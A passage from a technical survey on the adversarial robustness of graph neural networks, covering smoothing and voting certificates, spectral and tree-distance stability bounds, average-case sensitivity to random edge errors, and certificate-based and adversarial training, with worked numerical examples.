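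At $\beta = 0.5$, the noisy graph is completely random, and the certified accuracy is the same for every number of changes. Wang and colleagues note that the classifier then uses only the node features, so it is as over-robust as a classifier can be. On MUTAG, a smoothed network reached a certified accuracy of 45 per cent for five and ten changes and 40 per cent for 15. The dataset has two classes, so a classifier that always predicted the more common class would be right for at least half of the molecules, however many changes were made.

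### Noise for sparse graphs

The problem grows when the noise covers the whole graph. Noise that flips 10 per cent of Cora's 3.67 million node pairs adds some 366,000 false edges and leaves about 4,900 real ones, so an average paper has 270 false neighbours and fewer than four real ones. Reducing the noise doesn't solve this. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that flipping even 1 per cent of the pairs in Cora-ML would add about 28 edges per node, where the average degree is 6. Less noise also makes certificates harder to obtain, as the table above shows.

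They therefore use two probabilities, $p_-$ for deleting an existing edge and $p_+$ for adding a missing one. With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.0001$, the noise keeps about 2,200 of Cora's real edges and adds about 370 false ones, so the noisy graph has fewer edges than the original, but most of them are real.

The calculation is the same as before, with different probabilities for the attacked entry. Suppose the attacker adds one edge. On the original graph, the edge is almost always absent after the noise, and on the attacked graph, the noise removes it with probability 0.6. The top class then needs a probability above 83.3 per cent. If the attacker deletes an edge instead, the threshold is 70.0 per cent. With uniform noise that flips every pair with probability 0.0001, the threshold would be 99.995 per cent for either change.

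This advantage shrinks quickly for additions. The noise removes both of two added edges with a probability of only 0.36, and certifying the prediction then requires a top-class probability of about 99.99 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for two deletions. Raising $p_-$ helps against additions but also removes more of the real graph. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore state their certificates with separate budgets, $r_a$ for additions and $r_d$ for deletions.

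They also greatly reduced the computation. Grouping the noisy graphs by the number of flipped entries among those attacked gives only $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, whatever the size of the graph. In earlier methods, the number of groups grew with the square of the number of entries, or as $n^4$ for a graph with $n$ nodes. The certificate works for any GNN, for node or graph classification, and for binary features as well as edges.

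### Intercepting messages

An attacker who controls a whole node can change all its features at once. A certificate that counts changed entries treats this as a very large attack. These features can influence the target only through messages, so Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, block messages at random and bound the probability that any message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target.

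Let $\Delta$ be that probability. Whenever no message arrives, the network gives the same answer for the original and the attacked graph, so the attack can lower the probability of the top class by at most $\Delta$, however the attacker alters the features. With two classes, a top-class probability above $1/2 + \Delta$ is enough for a certificate. If the noise blocks each message with probability 0.7, messages from an attacker one step away reach the target with probability 0.3, and the top-class probability must be above 80 per cent. For an attacker two steps away with a single path to the target, the probability of reaching it falls to 0.09, and the threshold falls to 59 per cent.

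Scholten and colleagues report stronger guarantees for more distant attackers, which is consistent with this calculation. A second two-step path would raise $\Delta$ from 0.09 to 0.17. This helps explain why removing edges from the graph beforehand improved their certificates considerably. They call the method "gray-box" because it relies on message passing but not on the network's weights.

### Voting over subgraphs

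Smoothing certificates hold only with high confidence, because they depend on random samples. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) obtains guarantees that hold with certainty by dividing the graph in a fixed way. A hash function, which turns each edge's label into a number, assigns every edge to exactly one of $T$ subgraphs. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features. The GNN classifies the target in every subgraph, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

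Adding or deleting one edge changes one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. A changed vote can narrow the lead by two, so if the top class has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up has $c_b$, the result withstands

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 30 subgraphs and votes of 20, 7 and 3, the prediction withstands six changes, after which the count is at worst 14 to 13.

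An injected node can have many edges and so affect many subgraphs. Li and Wang's second version splits each undirected edge into two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. In every other subgraph the node has no outgoing edges and cannot influence any other node, so an injected node affects at most one vote, however many edges it has. The same holds for changes to an existing node's features, unless that node is the target. Every subgraph contains the target's features, so changing them can change every vote. The certificate therefore does not cover Li and Wang's example of fake users who edit their own profiles to avoid detection.

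Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70 per cent at 200 changes for node classification and about 60 per cent at ten changes for graph classification. These figures look far better than those for smoothing, but the number of subgraphs explains much of the difference. Since $M$ can't exceed $T/2$, certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs. Their version of Cora-ML has 2,995 papers and 8,416 edges, so each of 400 subgraphs would contain only about 21 edges. A paper with six links has a neighbour in at most six of the subgraphs. In the other 394, the network classifies the paper without any links and gives the same answer every time. The paper's certificate would therefore cover at least 193 changes with any network.

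In general, the winning class for a node with fewer than $T/2$ links is the class that the network gives it without any links. The edges of most nodes in such a graph therefore don't affect the voting classifier's predictions for those nodes, so nearly all its certified robustness could be over-robustness. Li and Wang stress that voting reduces accuracy only slightly, and on Cora-ML the first version lowers it from 73 to 70 per cent. However, ordinary GCNs reached 82.7 per cent on that dataset in Geisler and colleagues' work and 87.1 per cent in Gosch and colleagues' work. The loss may be small because the network made little use of the links even before voting was added.

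The same doubt applies to small graphs. The average molecule in the AIDS dataset has 16 bonds, so dividing such a molecule into 30 subgraphs leaves at least 14 of them with no bonds. Accuracy is still 98 per cent, compared with 99 for the ordinary GCN, which suggests that the atoms alone nearly determine the class.

Voting takes about $T$ runs of the network. On PubMed, certifying the test nodes by voting took 45 seconds, while Bi-RS, a smoothing method against injected nodes, took almost 17 hours with 50,000 samples. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, voting with 80 subgraphs raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72 to 68 per cent.

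### Which model and which changes

The methods differ most in which classifier they certify. An analyst can apply the two relaxations directly to an existing GCN, but using smoothing or voting requires replacing the network's answer with a majority over many runs.

| Method | Changes covered | Classifier covered | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear relaxation | edge deletions within local and global budgets | the original GCN | certain | many linear programmes per node |
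| Polynomial zonotopes | any combination of listed edges, small feature changes | the original GCN | certain | grows steeply with the number of layers |
| Uniform smoothing | edge additions and deletions within a global budget | smoothed version of any GNN | 99.9% confidence | 10,000 to 50,000 runs |
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | separate budgets for additions and deletions, also binary features | smoothed version of any GNN | chosen confidence | many runs |
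| Message interception | any features at the attacker's nodes | smoothed message-passing network | chosen confidence | many runs |
| Voting | edges, whole nodes, features of nodes other than the target | majority vote over subgraphs | certain | one run per subgraph |

The published certified accuracies cannot be used to rank the methods, because the studies allow different changes and certify different classifiers. Lu and colleagues showed by exact computation that 54 per cent of Cora's nodes withstand up to five deletions. Li and Wang's certified accuracy, 70 per cent at 200 changes, is higher because their classifier barely depends on the edges, and no bound on the original network could reach that figure. A fairer comparison would also report the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, since its certified accuracy is the same however many edges change.

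Certifying nodes one at a time also overstates how many predictions a single changed graph can flip. As *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) points out, flipping some predictions may require an edge that must be absent to flip others. A collective certificate accounts for these conflicts and bounds the number of predictions that can flip together. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) derives a guarantee of this kind for a GCN by bounding its outputs with polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities.

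## Stability bounds and average-case sensitivity

Unlike a certificate for a single prediction, a stability bound limits how far a network's output can move, and it holds for all pairs of graphs at once. It has the form

$$\lVert f(G') - f(G) \rVert \le C \cdot d(G, G'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between graphs and $C$ is the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the network but not on the particular change. If the right-hand side is too small to overcome a prediction's margin, the bound also certifies that prediction.

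Research in signal processing has mostly concluded from such bounds that GNNs are stable, while computer scientists have repeatedly made GNNs fail by changing a few edges. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model* calls these results somewhat contradictory, but both can be true, because an output change proportional to the change in the graph can still exceed a small margin. Whether it does depends on how large $C$ is and which changes are small under $d$.

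### One linear filter

The simplest case is a graph filter, which is a GNN without learned weight matrices or ReLU. Let $x$ hold one number per node, and let $S$ be the adjacency matrix or a scaled version of it. Then $Sx$ gives each node the weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers, $S^2x$ reaches two steps, and a filter combines these:

$$H(S)\,x = h_0 x + h_1 S x + h_2 S^2 x + \dots + h_K S^K x.$$

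Suppose the changed graph has the matrix $\hat S = S + E$. The term $Sx$ changes by $Ex$. For the next term,

$$\hat S^2 - S^2 = \hat S E + E S.$$

Write $\lVert E \rVert$ for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $E$ can lengthen a vector, and $\lambda$ for the larger of $\lVert S \rVert$ and $\lVert \hat S \rVert$. Each of the two products has a norm of at most $\lambda \lVert E \rVert$. In the same way, $\hat S^k - S^k$ splits into $k$ products, each with one factor $E$ and $k-1$ factors $S$ or $\hat S$. Adding everything up gives

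$$\lVert H(\hat S)x - H(S)x \rVert \;\le\; \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,|h_k|\,\lambda^{k-1} \Big)\, \lVert E \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert.$$

The sum in brackets is the Lipschitz constant, and it grows quickly with the number of steps $K$ if $\lambda$ is above 1.

The distance here is $\lVert E \rVert$, which measures how concentrated the changes are, not how many edges change. With the plain adjacency matrix, changing one undirected edge gives $\lVert E \rVert = 1$. Changing a thousand edges also gives 1 if no two of them share a node, but changing ten edges at the same node gives $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The norm therefore resembles a local budget more than a global one.

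With the degree scaling of the GCN, the effect of a change also depends on where in the graph it is made. The largest row sum of $|E|$, written $\lVert E \rVert_1$, is an upper bound on $\lVert E \rVert$ and is easier to calculate. If we leave out the link that a GCN adds from each node to itself, deleting one edge gives $\lVert E \rVert_1 \approx 0.71$ when every node has two neighbours and $0.03$ when every node has 50.

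### Layers, weights and ReLU

A layer of a GNN multiplies the filtered vectors by a weight matrix $\Theta$ and applies ReLU. The weights enlarge a difference by at most the factor $\lVert \Theta \rVert$, and ReLU never enlarges one. In the second layer the change has two sources, because the changed edges act on the old vectors and the vectors from the first layer have changed as well. Both sources have the same upper limit. Each further layer adds one more source, so for $L$ layers that each aggregate over one step,

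$$\lVert \hat X^{(L)} - X^{(L)} \rVert \;\le\; L\, \lambda^{L-1} \Big( \prod_{j=1}^{L} \lVert \Theta^{(j)} \rVert \Big) \lVert E \rVert \, \lVert X \rVert.$$

In a GCN, $\lambda$ is at most 1, and this becomes the worst-case bound that Kenlay and colleagues proved in 2021, as Zhang and colleagues restate it.

The product makes the bound loose in deep networks. With sum aggregation, a single node with 100 neighbours raises $\lambda$ to at least 10, so four layers contribute a factor of at least 4,000 before the weights are included. The bound also assumes that each layer's output is the worst possible input for the next, and that ReLU never removes any of the change. It limits the total change over all nodes but doesn't show how much any single node changes.

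### Bounds from graph frequencies

A sharper analysis looks at the eigenvalues of $S$. The eigenvectors of $S$ play the role of frequencies, and a filter multiplies the part of the signal that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector by $h(\lambda_i)$, where

$$h(\lambda) = \sum_k h_k \lambda^k.$$

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro point out in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) that this curve depends only on the filter's coefficients. The graph determines the eigenvectors and the points at which the curve is evaluated. Changing the graph shifts these points, so a filter is sensitive where its curve is steep.

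A change to the graph's matrix $S$ can be absolute, $\hat S = S + E$, or relative, $\hat S = S + ES + SE$, where strong connections change by more than weak ones. For example, if every edge weight grows by a fraction $\varepsilon$, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ moves to $(1+\varepsilon)\lambda$, and the filter's response $h(\lambda)$ changes by roughly $\varepsilon \lambda h'(\lambda)$. This change stays small at every frequency if $|\lambda h'(\lambda)| \le C$ for some constant $C$. Filters with this property are called integral Lipschitz, and their responses must flatten out at large eigenvalues.

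*Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) shows that the output of a GNN built from such filters changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the size of the relative change. For a single filter with one output feature, Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks: Architectures, Stability and Transferability*, give the bound

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \delta\sqrt{n})\,C + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

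where $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of the error matrix are from those of the graph. By its definition $\delta$ can be as large as 8. On a graph the size of Cora, the factor in brackets then reaches 417.

If $h$ is nearly flat at large eigenvalues, the filter cannot separate two signals that differ only there, so a linear filter cannot be both stable and able to separate such signals. Gama and colleagues argue that ReLU overcomes this limit by mixing frequencies. For example, the most rapidly varying signal on a ring of four nodes has the values 1, −1, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is half the original signal plus a constant of 1/2, and a stable filter in the next layer can detect that constant. This explains how a GNN can be stable and still separate such signals, but it does not guarantee that training finds such a network.

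The theory suits small changes in edge weights better than the addition or deletion of edges. In a graph of two nodes and one edge, deleting that edge is a relative change of $\varepsilon = 1/2$, which makes the omitted $\varepsilon^2$ terms too large to ignore. Gama and colleagues state that they are concerned with errors in the measured graph and gradual changes over time, not crafted attacks.

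Their distance also ignores which node is which. It is the smallest difference over all relabellings of the nodes, so two copies of the same graph have distance zero. The earlier swap replaced a link between two physics papers and a link between two biology papers with two links across the fields. If these four papers are the whole graph, it consists of two separate edges before and after the swap, so the distance is zero. The guarantee then applies only if the papers' features move with the labels. If the features stay with their papers, each paper receives a message from the other field instead of its own, and the output can change completely. For node classification, $E$ therefore has to be calculated without relabelling.

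### Comparing computation trees

Spectral distances ignore node features, although one neighbour's message may matter far more than another's. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares the computation trees that a GNN processes. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below those, and so on, with one level per layer. The distance between two trees is the difference between their root features plus a weighted term, the smallest total distance achievable by pairing the subtrees below the roots. If one root has fewer neighbours, blank subtrees fill the gaps. Matching all the trees of one graph to those of another in the same way gives the distance between the graphs.

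The proof bounds the difference between two nodes layer by layer. At each layer, the difference is at most that layer's Lipschitz constant times the cost of matching the nodes' neighbourhoods, so the constants multiply as before.

For the node with neighbours 3, 1 and −2 from the first section, the tree distance distinguishes edge deletions that the spectral distance does not. Deleting any one of the node's edges gives a spectral distance of $\lVert E \rVert = 1$. If the subtrees have weight 1 and blanks count as zero, the tree distance is 3, 1 or 2 for removing the neighbour 3, 1 or −2, respectively, which is exactly how much the sum of the neighbours changes. But if the neighbours 3 and −2 are both removed, the tree distance is 5 although the sum changes only from 2 to 1. The bound is five times too large here because the matching costs add up even when the effects of the deletions partly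 cancel.

The tree distance also misses any difference between graphs that message passing cannot detect. For example, deleting two edges from a ring of six nodes with identical features and adding two others can produce two separate triangles. Every node still has two identical neighbours, so all the computation trees are the same and the tree distance is zero. The spectral distance between the two graphs is 2, as large as the norm of the adjacency matrix. The zero tree distance correctly reflects that the network's output cannot change, but a chemist would call the two graphs different molecules, so a small tree distance does not mean that the correct label is the same.

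The distance has the advantage of covering injected nodes, because the two graphs may have different numbers of nodes. The matrix $E$ does not exist when the numbers differ. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model* acknowledges that its analysis does not cover node injection and suggests using matching distances to address this.

### The expected output change

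The bounds based on $\lVert E \rVert$ hold for the worst possible features, which may look nothing like real data. The expected squared change of Zhang and colleagues, defined in the first section, averages over features instead. For one feature per node, let $K_{uv}$ be the average of $X_u X_v$, so that $K$ records how strongly the values at any two nodes go together. Expanding the square gives

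$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_g X \rVert^2 = \sum_{u,v} K_{uv}\,(E_g^{\top} E_g)_{uv},$$

where $E_g$ is the change in the whole filter. This is an exact formula, not a bound, and it requires nothing about the distribution except $K$.

The correlations matter when changed edges share a node. Suppose each node sums its neighbours' values, which have mean 0 and mean square 1, and the edges from node $u$ to $v$ and $v'$ change. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the values at $v$ and $v'$. The expected squared change over the three nodes is $4 + 2\rho$ if both edges are new, and $4 - 2\rho$ if one is new and the other deleted. At $\rho = 0.8$, these are 5.6 and 2.4. Replacing a neighbour with a similar one therefore has little effect, while replacing it with an opposite one ($\rho = -0.8$) gives 5.6. This explains why DICE, a simple attack that deletes links within communities and adds links between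 them, works.

For filters that subtract neighbours' values instead of adding them, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker should either only add or only delete edges at each node. Their argument relies on the triangle inequality for the average squared difference between two nodes, but squared differences do not obey it. For example, suppose $u$ has the value 1 and its two potential neighbours have the values 0 and 2. The effects of adding both edges cancel at $u$, while adding one edge and deleting the other changes the output more.

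Averaging over features makes the most difference when $E_g$ has low rank, as it does when few edges change and the filter reaches only one step. If the features are equally likely to point in any direction, the worst squared change is at least $n/r$ times the average, where $r$ is the rank. If the data always take the worst possible form, the average equals the worst case. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rank with 10,000 random signals and simulated filter changes, and found that the average fell with the rank while the worst case stayed the same.

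Their bound for several layers is wrong as stated, because the proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares and so loses a cross term. Suppose six nodes each average over four neighbours, all features equal 1, and we delete three edges so that every node keeps three neighbours. If the layer still divides by four, the output after two layers falls from 1 to 9/16 at every node. The total squared change is 1.15, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.75. Adding the terms before squaring corrects the bound, and the corrected version still never exceeds the worst-case bound of Kenlay and colleagues.

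### Tests against worst-case features

Prob-PGD, which the first section compared with random edge changes, searches for the edges with the largest expected change. Zhang and colleagues also tested a search by Kenlay and colleagues that assumes worst-case features. The table gives the results for a GCN, averaged over ten trained models.

| | Unchanged graph | Random changes | Search with worst features | Search with expected change |
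|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, MUTAG | – | 2.24 | 1.95 | 3.09 |
| Output change, ENZYMES | – | 15.3 | 11.5 | 17.9 |
| Output change, Cora | – | 93 | 97 | 106 |
| Accuracy, MUTAG (%) | 70.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
| Accuracy, ENZYMES (%) | 56.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| Accuracy, Cora (%) | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 77.9 |

On both molecular datasets, the search with worst features moved the GCN's output less than random changes did. This is the best evidence for their claim that the worst-case measure can be misleading, since a method built on it picked edges that mattered little for the features actually present. (For networks that sum over neighbours, the same search did move the output more than random changes.)

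We can learn less about averages from this comparison, though, because Zhang and colleagues calculated $K$ from the features of the graph under attack. With that choice, the "expected" change is exactly the change in a linear filter's output on those features. Prob-PGD therefore used real data that was not available to the competing method.

The budgets were also large. Five per cent of $n^2$ is 16 changes in a molecule of 18 atoms, which has about 20 bonds. As a result, many of the changed graphs no longer resemble the original molecule. On Cora, 1,000 changes chosen for their expected effect lowered the GCN's accuracy by about two points. PR-BCD, which uses the labels, lowered a GCN's accuracy by 18 points on the related Cora-ML graph with a budget of a tenth of the edges. A large change in the output did not mean many flipped predictions, as with the sum-aggregating network on MUTAG.

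### Random errors in the edges

*Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Sensitivity under Probabilistic Error Model* uses a random-error model in which each existing edge disappears with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and each missing edge appears with probability $\varepsilon_2$, all independently. In a graph with $n$ nodes, the number of changes at a node with $d$ neighbours is the sum of two binomial variables, with means $\varepsilon_1 d$ and $\varepsilon_2 (n-1-d)$. From their distributions one can calculate the expected value of $\lVert E \rVert_1$, which for the plain adjacency matrix is the largest number of changes at any node. The calculation treats the numbers of changes at different nodes as independent, although each edge belongs to two nodes, but this can only make the result too high.

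Because the measure is a maximum, it mostly reflects the best-connected nodes. If 10 per cent of links disappear, a paper with 100 links loses ten on average, and a paper with four links usually loses one or none.

In tests on Cora with 101 random graphs per setting, the calculated value closely matched the actual $\lVert E \rVert_1$ for the plain adjacency matrix but was much looser for the degree-scaled matrix. One reason is that the derivation replaces the difference between an edge's old and new weights with their sum. If every node has four neighbours and nothing changes, the formula gives 2 instead of 0. The formula also leaves out the weights of added neighbours. If every node goes from four neighbours to 100 through additions alone, the true row sum is 1.92, above the supposed limit of 1.04.

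The tested error rates were high for additions. Even the lowest value of $\varepsilon_2$, 3 per cent, adds about 110,000 false edges to Cora's 5,278 real ones, or about twenty for each. Few databases contain such a high proportion of errors. A realistic model of a sparse graph needs a far smaller $\varepsilon_2$, as the noise for smoothing did.

To get from the edges to the output of a GNN, the paper bounds the expected change layer by layer:

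$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat X_L - X_L \rVert \;\le\; C_\sigma B_L\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert E \rVert_1 + C_\sigma D_L.$$

Here $C_\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of the last activation function, and $B_L$ and $D_L$ collect the weights and the norms from earlier layers. For networks with more than one layer, $D_L$ includes the variance of the output change in the previous layer, which one has to estimate by simulating the network on randomly changed graphs. The same simulation gives the average output change directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining the change than for predicting it.

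In simulations with deletion probabilities from 5 to 30 per cent, the output change grew roughly in proportion to $\lVert E \rVert$. It grew faster for GIN, which sums over neighbours, than for a linear network with degree scaling. The simulations tested fixed, trained networks, but they measured output changes, not flipped predictions.

### When removing every edge changes little

Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, found almost no response to random edge changes when GNNs identified cancer subtypes from measurements of gene activity. Every patient has the same graph, in which edges link genes known to interact, and the measurements are the node features. The team removed random edges, up to all of them, and tested two published GNNs, averaging over ten runs. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.4 per cent, for one variant on one dataset with every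 edge removed.

This could mean that the networks are very stable, or that they made little use of the graph, which would be over-robustness if the interactions matter for the diagnosis. The accuracy curve would be the same in either case, so Coşkun and colleagues added two comparisons.

They first tested models that never see the graph. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, was more accurate than both GNNs were with the intact graph. The GNNs could also easily bypass the graph, because both include an ordinary neural network that processes the measurements in parallel.

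The second comparison used artificial data in which the edges were certain to help. The graph had two groups of 16 nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and no links between groups. In each sample, one group drew its features from an "active" distribution and the other from an "inactive" one, and the two distributions overlapped by 90 per cent. This time the GNNs did better than the models without a graph, and their accuracy responded to edge changes. It stayed stable until about 30 per cent of the edges were removed and then declined. Adding up to 40 per cent more edges at random did little harm, but at 80 per cent every training run ended with accuracy near chance.

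Coşkun and colleagues conclude that the medical networks hardly used the graph, and the two comparisons support this. The conclusion does not hold for every GNN in the field. They cite EMOGI, a network for finding cancer genes, whose performance dropped substantially when its developers rewired the edges while keeping all degrees the same. The cancer-subtype networks were also sensitive to some changes. One variant without the parallel network mostly failed to train once the added edges reached 1.6 times the original number.

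The training losses stopped falling on heavily altered graphs, which indicates that the team retrained the networks for each graph. This limits what the whole experiment shows, because retraining lets a network learn to rely on the features when the edges become useless. A network with fixed weights could be more sensitive to the same deletions.

### Accidental errors and deliberate changes

Average-case measures are useful when changes to the graph are not chosen to cause harm. For example, a biologist whose interaction database has missing entries wants to know how much those gaps are likely to reduce accuracy. A worst-case guarantee assumes the most damaging gaps, so it could lead the biologist to reject a graph neural network that would work well.

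Many predictions can be fragile even when the average sensitivity is low. Lu and colleagues found 580 papers in Cora whose predicted class flips after one link is deleted. Suppose each of these predictions depends on exactly one critical link, and the archive omits one link in 20 at random. About 29 of the 580 predictions would flip, roughly 1 per cent of all papers. Someone who knew the critical links and could delete one for each paper would flip all 580.

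The average also gives little information about rare inputs. The only general limit that Zhang and colleagues derive from it uses Markov's inequality, which allows a squared change of at least ten times the average in up to 10 per cent of cases.

Accidental errors can do more harm than the average suggests when they are concentrated on a few nodes. In the artificial data of Coşkun and colleagues, a GCN withstood the random loss of 30 per cent of the edges. But cutting off two nodes, which removes at most 24 per cent of the edges, made the GCN less accurate than a network that did not use the graph. Moving three of a group's 16 nodes to the other group had the same effect. Real databases have gaps of this kind because they lack most of the interactions of little-studied genes.

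## Training methods that reduce sensitivity

A developer who finds a network too sensitive can train it differently. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on the original graph. Robust training looks for weights that make the loss small on the most damaging graph in the perturbation set $Q$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{G' \in Q} \; \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\, y_v\big),$$

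where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y_v$ is the label of node $v$ and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. This is a min-max problem, with a maximum over graphs inside a minimum over weights.

The inner maximum, the largest loss over graphs in $Q$, is as hard to compute as the worst-case margin, and it changes whenever the weights do. Training therefore usually replaces it with an estimate. Attack-based training minimises the loss on one graph that an attack finds in $Q$, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Certificate-based training minimises an upper bound on the maximum, which follows from the certificate's lower bound on the margin.

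Two nodes from earlier sections show the size of these errors. Each node's score is the absolute value of the sum of its neighbours' values, the competing class always scores 1/2, and the loss for a margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. When the neighbours are 3, 5, 6 and −6 and two deletions are allowed, the worst margin is −1/2 and the loss is 0.97, but greedy search only finds a margin of 1/2 and a loss of 0.47. When the neighbours are 3, 5, 8 and −12 and one deletion is allowed, the true worst loss is 0.47, but the bounds give 0.97.

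A low certificate-based loss guarantees a low worst-case loss, but training on it may reduce accuracy to prevent prediction changes that cannot happen. After attack-based training, a low loss can mean either that the network is robust or that this particular attack no longer works on it. Distinguishing between the two requires a stronger test.

Neither method can correct a badly chosen perturbation set. If $Q$ contains changes that alter the correct label, as it often did under ordinary budgets in the block model, training makes the network over-robust.

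### Certificates as a loss

Certificate-based training of GNNs began with robustness to changes in node features. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann train a GCN with one hidden layer on graphs whose nodes are papers with binary features, and keep all edges fixed. An attacker may change up to 1 per cent of the features at each node, with a limit on the total number of changes across the target node's neighbourhood.

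Their certificate replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities and gives a lower bound $\underline{m}_c$ on the margin over each competing class $c$. Any feasible solution of the dual linear programme gives a valid bound, so training can use a fixed formula instead of solving the programme. Evaluating the formula takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Cora-ML, this substitution lowers the average number of feature changes that the method can certify by only 0.54. The formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can raise the bound directly.

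The robust cross-entropy loss puts these bounds in place of the ordinary margins:

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_c}\Big).$$

It never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins of nodes that already have a certificate. The robust hinge loss stops at a chosen margin $M$:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(G)_v,\, y\big) + \sum_{c \ne y} \max(0,\; M - \underline{m}_c).$$

Its first term is the ordinary loss of the exact network. Zügner and Günnemann set the margin $M$ to 2.2, which in a two-class problem corresponds to a 90 per cent probability for the labelled class under the worst change. A third version adds the hinge penalty for unlabelled nodes, using the predicted class in place of the label. It uses a smaller margin of 0.4, because a large one would make the network confident in its wrong predictions.

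The table gives the accuracy on unlabelled nodes and the percentage of nodes certified against 12 changed features, the budget used in training.

| Training loss | CiteSeer, certified | CiteSeer, accuracy | Cora-ML, certified | Cora-ML, accuracy | PubMed, certified | PubMed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 17 | 67 | 54 | 83 | 15 | 86 |
| Robust cross-entropy | 58 | 69 | 77 | 83 | 62 | 84 |
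| Robust hinge | 54 | 68 | 74 | 83 | 62 | 85 |
| Robust hinge, all nodes | 76 | 68 | 91 | 83 | 63 | 86 |

Robust training can raise the certified share by tightening the bounds as well as by making more nodes robust. On CiteSeer, most of the gain must come from more nodes being robust. After ordinary training, Zügner and Günnemann found damaging feature changes for two thirds of the nodes, so at most a third were robust. After robust training, 76 per cent were certified as robust. By the same reasoning, at least 16 points of the gain on Cora-ML come from more nodes being robust.

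Accuracy on labelled PubMed nodes fell from 99 per cent to about 90, close to the accuracy on unlabelled nodes. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes did not rise, so the network only fitted its training labels less closely, although the paper interprets the change as a sign of better generalisation. On CiteSeer, training against 48 changes instead of 12 lowered accuracy from 99 to 87 per cent on labelled nodes and from 68 to 66 per cent on unlabelled nodes.

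Bojchevski and Günnemann apply both losses to edge changes in their PageRank model. Policy iteration gives the exact worst-case margin under local budgets, and its gradient is simple. By Danskin's theorem, one can differentiate a minimum by finding the minimising graph and differentiating there as if the graph were fixed. With $\pi^*_t(u)$ for the PageRank of node $u$ in the worst graph,

$$\frac{\partial m^*_{y,c}(t)}{\partial H_{u,y}} = \pi^*_t(u), \qquad \frac{\partial m^*_{y,c}(t)}{\partial H_{u,c}} = -\pi^*_t(u).$$

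In the earlier example with nodes $t$, $a$ and $b$, the walk from $t$ never reaches $b$ on the original graph, so $b$ has no effect on ordinary training. The walk does reach $b$ on the worst graph, so robust training also raises the score of the correct class at $b$.

The margins are exact, but with more than two classes the loss is an overestimate. Each competing class can have its own worst graph, so the loss may add up damage that no single graph could cause. The method also takes more computation than the feature certificate, because the worst graphs depend on the scores $H$ and need recomputing as training proceeds, with up to 30 runs of policy iteration for the six classes of CiteSeer.

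Bojchevski and Günnemann trained against deletions only, with a local budget of up to $d - 1$ changes at a node of degree $d$. They kept enough edges fixed to connect the whole graph. The share of certified nodes rose by around 13 per cent at this budget and by less at others. On CiteSeer, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with the robust cross-entropy loss and to 0.73 with the hinge loss. Because the certificate is exact, no stronger attack within the same local budgets can undo the gain in certified nodes. This guarantee doesn't cover added edges, which did much more damage than deletions to this model in the tests without robust training.

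### When the test nodes are in the training graph

Adversarial training uses an attack for the inner maximum. In each round, it attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the changed graph. Kaidi Xu and colleagues, who brought PGD to graphs in 2019, reported that this made GCNs more robust. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues attribute most of that gain to something other than the adversarial training.

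The problem is that researchers usually use datasets like Cora in a "transductive" setting, where the training graph already contains the test nodes with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. If an attacker changes the edges after training, a defence can restore a stored copy of the original graph before every prediction. This defence is perfectly robust and as accurate as the undefended network.

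A network that always restores the original graph solves the min-max problem, with misclassification as the loss, if its ordinary error is as low as possible. The perturbation set contains the original graph, so no network's worst-case error can be lower than its ordinary error. For a network that always restores the original graph, the two errors are equal. But such a network has learned nothing about how to handle a changed graph.

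Real networks can do something similar through self-training, which Xu and colleagues combined with adversarial training. Self-training first trains one network on the labelled nodes, then trains a second on all nodes, using the first network's predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones, including the test nodes. The second network therefore learns the predictions that the first made for the test nodes from the unchanged graph.

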